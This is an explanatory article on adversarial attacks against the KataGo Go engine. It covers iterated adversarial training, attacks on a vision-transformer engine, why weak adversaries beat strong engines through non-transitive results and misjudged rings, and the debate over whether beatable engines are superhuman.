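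| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Most victim visits in the adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5114 | |

Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversary played badly apart from its trick. In the first round, the victim stopped improving after 14 of the 61 GPU-days, and the researchers continued only because they hoped to eliminate the remaining losses.

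The attacks kept changing in small ways. The second adversary built a very large group inside the ring, the seventh and eighth used ko fights there, and the ninth settled on a small diamond. A person can stop all of these attacks by capturing the inner group before the adversary captures the ring. The victims had to learn to counter each variation separately. They kept what they had learned, probably because their training window was large enough to include games from every earlier round.

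Attack took 18 times as much compute as defence over the nine rounds, or about 15 times as much without the ninth adversary, which took 1005 GPU-days and which no victim trained against. The victim also had an easier task, since it only had to beat one known opponent, while the adversary had to find an attack that still worked. The ratio therefore shows that defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute, but not how much compute it would take to defend against all attacks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that faster ways of finding attacks would allow many more rounds.

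The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against victims with search, but the ninth adversary beat all of the victims, even at 4096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think it more likely that the weak adversaries got stuck refining the first trick that partly worked than that v5, v6 and v8 were more robust.

The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, without having trained against it. Nine rounds of direct play had left some of the same weaknesses as a year of training on selected positions.

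The ninth adversary's share of its victim's compute, 26%, is harder to interpret than the other shares because 6332 GPU-days count towards both the attacker's and the victim's totals. Those GPU-days trained the cyclic-adversary and the first eight iterated adversaries, which were needed to train v9, and the ninth adversary continued from the eighth. An attacker who already had the eighth adversary would have needed only 1005 more GPU-days.

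### Attacking only the final engine

The ninth adversary benefited from predecessors that had trained against each earlier version of the victim in turn, but an outside attacker might have access only to v9. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained atari-adversary and stall-adversary against v9 without using v1 to v8.

Atari-adversary leads the victim to connect its ring with bamboo joints. Each joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally a safe connection because the player can still connect if the opponent plays in the gap. The adversary surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones in atari, and finally threatens to cut a joint. The victim should capture some of these stones, but it connects the joint instead. This fills one of the victim's own last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

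After about 500 GPU-days of training, this adversary won more than 60% of games against v9 at 256 visits. The original cyclic-adversary had needed more training to beat Latest, so at moderate search, the nine rounds of hardening had not increased the compute needed for a successful attack.

Against a victim using 4096 visits, its win rate was only 4%, and training had stopped helping. Stall-adversary, which passes on its first few moves before building a ring, did about as badly there. When limited to 64 visits instead of 600, gift-adversary, atari-adversary and stall-adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games against their victims, so they don't beat victims using 512 visits merely because they search further.

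It is unclear whether more training would have helped against a victim with more search. Atari-adversary had used only 5% as much compute as v9, and the original cyclic-adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat a searching victim. The ninth adversary's results show that v9 has weaknesses at 65,536 visits. Both outside attackers failed to find them, which is evidence of partial protection, but two runs are too few to show how strong that protection is.

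### How the starting checkpoint shapes the attack

Victim-play reinforces strategies that already win. A late checkpoint can surround a ring, so its first successful move sequences are likely to be variants of that strategy. The early checkpoint can capture large groups but does not yet specialize in rings, so training can more easily lead to a different strategy. Tseng and colleagues used the early checkpoint for some runs because they wanted different attacks.

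One of those runs produced the gift attack, the only attack in the table that doesn't use a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which the victim gives it two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. Superko forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups becomes alive. The mistake is surprising because KataGo trained with superko and receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The gift wouldn't help the victim even without the rule.

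The gift attack works less well as the victim searches more, because the danger is only a few moves ahead and the adversary can't push it further away. For the attack to work, the victim must search enough near the gift to want to play it, but not enough to notice what follows. Pelrine could strike this balance only when the victim searched very little. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game from March 2024 in which he beat the December 2023 network at one visit, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

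Training from the early checkpoint doesn't always produce a non-cyclic attack. The atari attack also started from that checkpoint and became cyclic, but it still left many stones in atari, as the checkpoint had.

Starting from a late checkpoint may also help an attack work against deep search, since the adversary could already beat a strong victim that searched. Both attacks from the early checkpoint failed at high visit counts, while continuous-adversary, big-adversary and the ninth adversary all started late and won a substantial share of games at 65,536 visits. But stall-adversary also started late, and it failed at 4096 visits.

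Total compute could explain the same pattern. The three adversaries that kept winning had used between 3671 and 7337 GPU-days, including the training of their starting checkpoints, while the three that failed had used between 1401 and 2434. These runs can't show whether the starting checkpoint or the amount of training mattered more. Chance may also have mattered, because an adversary that happens to find a fragile trick early can spend the rest of its training improving it.

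Tseng and colleagues also tried starting an adversary from Latest, which would require access to its weights. The adversary's win rate against Latest stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which point other runs had shown clear progress. Strong play was apparently a poor starting point for finding an exploit, though the adversary might have improved with longer training.

### Attacking a vision transformer

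The third defence was to change the network's design. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer divides the board into small patches and relates them all directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that its rating is just below the highest human rating at 32,768 visits and above it at 65,536. Using many parallel search threads, it won two of three games against professionals.

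The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this transformer network at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also did well against a small convolutional network that the researchers had trained for comparison, so it wasn't relying on a flaw specific to transformers.

Retraining the adversary took 73% as much compute as training the transformer it attacked. Including the original adversary's training, the total was more than four times the compute used to train the transformer. The experiment shows that changing the architecture didn't remove the weakness, but it gives little evidence of how much compute it would take to attack a transformer trained as much as KataGo.

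### How much protection the defences gave

None of the defences made an engine safe from new attacks. Almost all of the new attacks still captured rings, and KataGo's developer doubts that the differences between them mean much. He pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about this work, that the atari and transformer attacks are still attacks on cyclic groups.

More search also helped the victim less than expected against the strongest adversaries. As a victim's visits increase, it soon wins nearly every game against a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed. Tseng and colleagues found that the victim needed more search to reach the same win rate against these adversaries, although they are much weaker players than the copy.

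The defences still made the attack harder. At 4096 visits, the original adversary beat Latest in 97.3% of games, while the best retrained adversaries won between 47% and 75% of games against the hardened convolutional networks, after using 1.5 to 3.3 times as much compute in total. FAR AI's version of *Beyond the Board* also describes attacks on the December 2023 network as harder to execute and its defences as incomplete.

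The attacks on KataGo's own hardened networks used between 6% and 13% as much compute as the victim's training, compared with 10% for the original attack. The absolute amount of attack compute had generally risen, but so had KataGo's training compute, mostly through ordinary self-play. The similar percentages therefore don't mean that attacks had stayed as easy to find.

Wang and colleagues thought that much more training on adversarial positions might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute. The later experiments neither confirm this nor rule it out. KataGo's May 2024 network had far more of this training than the May 2023 one but lost more often to its best adversary, big-adversary, at 4096 visits. This may only mean that big-adversary's training went unusually well, because the minimum compute needed for a successful attack remains unknown for both networks.

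The May 2024 network is also the newest KataGo network in these experiments. Tseng and colleagues left out the 28-block networks because using them would have required updating their modified version of the engine. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published attack by a trained adversary on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack on KataGo as its example.

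The 18-block design that Tseng and colleagues beat is still in use. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat at assigned tasks, uses an 18-block network as its Go opponent. The agents start from favourable positions and make at most eight moves per game, so their results wouldn't show whether the network can resist an adversary trained to beat it.

KataGo's new transformers are harder to judge from the existing evidence, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked was trained with less than 2% of the compute used for the May 2024 network. They also cite ResTNet, a design by T.-L. Wu and colleagues (2024) that combines convolutions with a transformer. On a set of cyclic positions, ResTNet was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

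## Why a weak player can beat a strong one

The cyclic-adversary wins 97.3% of its games against Latest at 4096 visits, where Latest would almost certainly beat any professional in normal play. Yet a novice can beat the cyclic-adversary. Results like these are non-transitive, meaning that A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but A does not usually beat C.

### The adversaries against people

A Go novice on Wang and colleagues' team played the strongest versions of both adversaries. The novice won all four games shown in the paper, one with each colour against each adversary. The novice beat the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and won overwhelmingly against the pass-adversary.

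Four games by one person are weak evidence, but the team also ran the cyclic-adversary on the KGS server for a month as Adversary 0. It played more than 2300 games against the public and ranked around 17 kyu. Kyu ranks go from about 30 for a beginner down to 1, and stronger players hold dan ranks. GnuGo, an older open-source program, ranks between 10 and 11 kyu on the same server, about six grades above the adversary.

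The adversary may have lost some of these games only because its search modelled people as if they were Latest playing without search. But the circle doesn't depend on the novice's win, because it requires only that someone who loses to KataGo can beat the adversary. Even if a better model of humans had raised the adversary by 15 grades, to 2 kyu, professionals would still beat it easily.

### Why ratings cannot express this

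A rating system gives each player one number and makes the player with the higher number the favourite. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, so no three ratings can make the winner the favourite in every pairing.

The size of the contradiction is easier to see with an example. Wang and colleagues put GnuGo 2099 Elo points below the AlphaZero replica that Timbers and colleagues attacked. Under the Elo formula, a player 2100 points weaker should win a share of

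1 / (1 + 10<sup>2100/400</sup>) ≈ 1 / 178,000

or about one game in 180,000. The adversary ranks below GnuGo, and Latest at 4096 visits is probably stronger than the replica, so the adversary should win even less often. It won 973 games out of 1000.

Its few wins against ELF OpenGo are almost as hard to reconcile with its rank. One of the paper's authors explained why in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post of February 2023. A player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3245, which is within the world's top 250. ELF is probably stronger than that human. The adversary's rating therefore depends on whose games the calculation uses:

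| Opponents | Result | Strength it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Latest, 4096 visits | 97.3% wins | about 620 points above Latest |
| ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | 3.5% wins | a top-250 professional or better |
| Public players on KGS | 17 kyu | a novice |

Wang and colleagues also assume that ratings are transitive, at least among strong players, when they estimate KataGo's own strength. The circle of results depends only on the order of the players, not on the distances between them, so this assumption does not make the reasoning circular. ELF's 20 wins against top professionals and the original KataGo's wins against ELF support that order. Ratings also work fairly well among KataGo's self-play networks, which gain similar numbers of rating points from extra search.

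The rating gaps are less reliable. Wang and colleagues estimated the AlphaZero replica's human rating by comparing it with several players of known strength. The estimate was 3174 when they started from GnuGo, and 3419 or 3813 when they started from Pachi, another open-source program, depending on how much search Pachi used. A chain of results through Lee Sedol, the professional who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, made the replica slightly stronger than him. The estimates differ by more than 600 points, even though none of these chains includes an adversary. Some of the spread comes from converting between rating scales, and some from very one-sided match-ups, where a few games can change the estimated gap a lot.

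### An easier task than playing Go well

An adversary has to play well only in positions that its victim allows. If each player always has 200 legal moves and a game lasts 200 moves, there are 200<sup>200</sup>, or about 10<sup>460</sup>, possible games. If the victim always gives the same reply in the same position, only the adversary's 100 moves can vary, which leaves 200<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>230</sup>. That is still far too many to explore, but the adversary needs only one plan that works, whereas KataGo needs a good answer to every plan an opponent might try.

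If the adversary wins this way, its skill should disappear when the opponent replies differently, and it mostly does. The pass-adversary lost its ability to beat checkpoint 127 as it specialised in beating Latest, and the cyclic-adversary rarely beats other engines. A human who answers a threat that KataGo would ignore also leads the game into positions the adversary didn't train on. The task is narrow, which helps explain why a network with only 6 blocks is enough.

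Training against a fixed opponent means the adversary faces only a narrow range of positions, which makes a flaw easier to find, but KataGo's flaw has to come from its own training. An adversary trained against a perfect player would also face a narrow range of positions and would have nothing to exploit.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Self-play trains a network to evaluate the positions that arise when it plays itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions in games against the pass-adversary are so different that the victim's value head fails. In the 250 test games, Latest without search predicted an almost certain win in games that it was about to lose, and the mean squared error of its score prediction was 49,742.

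Most of that error comes from a consistent overestimate. Latest overestimated its margin by about 221 points on average, and the square of this is about 98% of the mean squared error. Its estimates consistently included territory that the scoring rules would not give it. If strange positions had simply made the estimates erratic, the errors would probably have varied much more from game to game.

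These errors don't show how often such positions came up in KataGo's self-play.

The victim's predictions were also badly wrong in the cyclic attack. Latest's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. On average, in games the adversary won, the victim's prediction error stayed high until about 40 to 50 moves from the end. In some games, the victim's estimate swung wildly before the error fell. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

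#### How rare the rings are, and why that might matter

David Wu roughly estimated in a comment on the same LessWrong post that large rings not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators treat it as news.

Wu also suggested why a network might learn the wrong rule from such data. In a convolutional network, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long chain of stones, the network could pass running totals along it. For example, if the total from a stone's eastern neighbour is three and the stone itself touches one more liberty, the network passes a total of four to the west. If the chain does not form a loop, this method counts every liberty correctly.

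Because a ring has no ends, the network can count the same liberties more than once. In a ring of 20 stones with five liberties, a message returns to its starting point after 20 steps with a total of five, and after 40 steps the total is ten. This makes the group look much safer than it is. To count correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, and gradient descent is unlikely to find this more complicated method if the simple one works in over 99.9% of games. Wu was more than 70% confident in this general account, including the role of scarce data.

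The post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. When Wu edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the network itself, comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the score and the best moves were almost the same. Many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the two positions very differently. In the Latest checkpoint, the difference was concentrated in two or three of the 256 channels of layer 26. KataGo's later training on rings changed the same channels. In a control pair, where the ring was broken in both positions, moving a stone had no such effect. This is good evidence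 that the ring itself causes the error, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice. Wang and colleagues also caution that the fault may start in an earlier layer.

KataGo's inputs mark groups with one, two or three liberties, so the correct count is available shortly before the capture. The victim often still predicts a win at that point, which fits the counting theory poorly and means that later layers must be failing to use the input or overriding it.

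#### Whether rarity is enough

If this explanation is right, more examples should help, and training KataGo on ring positions did help. Within two months, Wu saw the network's predictions for many of them change dramatically. KataGo also learned the unusual moves that some variations of an opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger require, after its developers added many examples to its training.

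A pattern can be common and still be hard for a network to learn. Ladders, for example, are a tactic that beginners learn early and that comes up all the time. But Go engines in general have had trouble judging whether a ladder works, sometimes even with thousands of visits, because the answer can depend on a stone at the other end of the board. KataGo needed a hand-written routine to solve this.

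The network's design can't be the only cause of the ring weakness either. Wu found that three independent engines, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, all badly misjudge rings, which fits his theory because they are all convolutional. He said at the time that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues later beat a transformer with a retrained adversary, even though transformers don't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Like the other engines, the transformer was trained by self-play.

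Self-play may also keep rare positions rare. If a network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it has no reason to defend the ring when playing one side or to attack it when playing the other, so the games don't expose the mistake. An adversary trained from random weights doesn't start with this error, and it learns from the results of games in which the ring dies.

### What self-play guarantees

One might still expect enough self-play to remove every weakness, because a player training against itself always faces an opponent that tries to beat it. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play do converge to an unexploitable strategy, citing fictitious play, which Brown described in 1951, and its 2015 extension by Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver.

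The table shows, with a small example, why the idealisation matters. A 1 means that the row player usually beats the column player, and a −1 means that it usually loses. The complete player is an imaginary one that plays as well as KataGo and also judges rings correctly.

| | KataGo | Adversary | Novice | Complete player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Adversary | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
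| Novice | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Complete player | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that training always replaces the current player with the weakest one that beats it. If it starts from KataGo, it finds the adversary. The weakest player that beats the adversary is the novice. Leaving aside the complete player, the weakest that beats the novice is KataGo. Each new player beats the one before it, but after three steps training is back where it started. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the hidden assumption in self-play that a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones.

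Remembering one earlier opponent is enough to escape in this example. If each new player must beat both KataGo and the adversary, only the complete player qualifies.

In fictitious play, each new player is the best reply to the average of all earlier opponents. Suppose that training can't find the complete player, and that ties between replies are broken in favor of the newcomer. The sequence is then KataGo once, the adversary twice, the novice three times, KataGo three times, the adversary three times, and so on. The current player keeps changing, but each player's share of the history approaches one third. Picking one of the three at random with equal probability is unexploitable within the group, because each player beats one, loses to one and ties with itself.

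The guarantee therefore applies to the average of all the players, while people who use KataGo play against a single network. It also requires an exact best reply at every step, which nobody can compute for Go.

#### Did KataGo's training go in circles?

Balduzzi and colleagues say that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as rock-paper-scissors and poker. Go has neither, so cycles are less expected there. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play can provably converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but such a proof doesn't guarantee convergence for a finite network that is trained on a tiny fraction of all positions.

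If KataGo had been learning to defend rings and then forgetting how, some checkpoints should have resisted the cyclic attack. The attack worked against checkpoint 127, Latest, and the last 60-block network from before KataGo's training on rings. These are only a few checkpoints from a long training run, but it seems more likely that KataGo had never learned the defence. The victims in the nine rounds of adversarial training also kept their defences against earlier adversaries.

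The lack of a guarantee explains why self-play could leave a flaw behind. The rarity of rings explains better why it left this one.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) gave a reason to expect that a strong engine would rarely lose to a weak player. They picture the possible ways of playing a game as a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width stands for how many cycles exist among players at that level, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. There are few ways to play extremely badly, many ways to play moderately well, and few ways to play extremely well. Differences in style can therefore decide games in the wide middle, while results near the narrow top should depend mostly on skill.

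They proved that the middle is enormous: Go contains a circle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. The proof builds these strategies directly:

1. Each player gets half of the board and can place stones there without any captures. The order in which a player fills the 180 points can encode about 1000 bits, which is enough to give each of 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies its own number.
2. Each player reads the other's number from the stones.
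3. Both consult the same table, which lists who should win for every pair of numbers, and the loser resigns.

The table can contain any results, so it can contain a cycle that runs through all the strategies. Nobody trying to win would play this way, so the proof does not show whether cycles exist among strong players.

For those, Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments. They generated about 1000 players per game by varying the depth and random seed of search programs, including some that tried to lose, and played them all against each other. The results for Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards had the expected shape. They also ran a training scheme much like the one in the table above, which picked the weakest new player that beat a stored group of players on average. With small groups, the training cycled in every game except artificial ones without cycles. With large enough groups, it reached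 the best player in almost all the experiments on real games.

#### How the KataGo result bears on it

Wang and colleagues take the hypothesis to imply that match-ups involving an engine as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and they present their adversaries as evidence against this. In the simplest version of the model, every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, so all three must share a layer. Either that layer spans an extremely wide range of skill or KataGo is far from the top.

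Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games don't divide into such neat layers. They use a looser method that finds the best unexploitable mixture of players, puts everyone in that mixture into the top cluster, removes them, and repeats. In the table above, this method puts the complete player alone in the top cluster and the other three together in the next. Without the complete player, which nobody has built, KataGo shares the top cluster with the adversary and the novice. Adding a professional who beats both the adversary and the novice would push the novice down a cluster, but the adversary would stay in the top cluster with KataGo.

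The experiments on small boards could not have revealed this, because none of the sampled players had trained to beat a particular opponent. The paper's data from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, are closer to the KataGo case because some of the 900 agents were trained specifically to exploit others. Czarnecki and colleagues note that non-transitive results began to appear as these exploiters joined. They also warn that reinforcement learning may find very weak strategies that still beat the opponents it was given, which describes the cyclic-adversary well.

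The hypothesis survives in a weaker form. Go has a perfect strategy, which no opponent can beat on average if the two players take each colour once, so circles must disappear at the very top. The KataGo result shows that a program can play better than every human and still be too far from the top for circles to disappear. *A-PSRO* (2023), a later paper on learning strategies, treats the spinning-top shape as shown by earlier studies, but the evidence for full-size Go doesn't support that much confidence.

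### Is a beatable engine superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* bases its claim on wins by humans. Its author had assumed that the adversary must be a strong general player whose wins no human could copy, but Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur (about 6 dan, according to the post), copied them. He beat one bot that had a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues say a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have used the cyclic attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

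Several commenters also objected to the post's original claim that Go was no longer "solved", because a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known. Go has never been solved in that sense. The author agreed to rename the post.

The more serious objection was that people found this weakness through a training run that used a sizeable fraction of KataGo's own compute, not by playing, and a human then carried out the plan. The author compared this with ordinary preparation, arguing that a chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a refutation of one of his openings and wins with it has still beaten Carlsen. The critic replied that it would be a borderline case if the player could have queried a simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

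The asymmetry raised in that reply is real. Nobody can train against a fixed copy of a professional for a million games, so nobody knows how exploitable a human would be under the same conditions. A professional who lost to a strange trick would also change their play after a game or two, whereas KataGo's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. Still, this doesn't excuse KataGo's mistakes. A professional surely has weaknesses that a tireless opponent could find, but is very unlikely to lose forty stones again and again by missing a defensive move that someone with a few months' experience might see.

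Both sides can be right because they define "superhuman" differently. Wang and colleagues use it to mean winning almost every game against people who play normally, and Latest with enough search met that standard in 2022 and still does. The other side uses it to mean that no human can reliably beat the engine, which has not been true of Latest since Pelrine learned the attack. A rating can only measure superhuman play in the first sense, because it averages over the opponents an engine has played.
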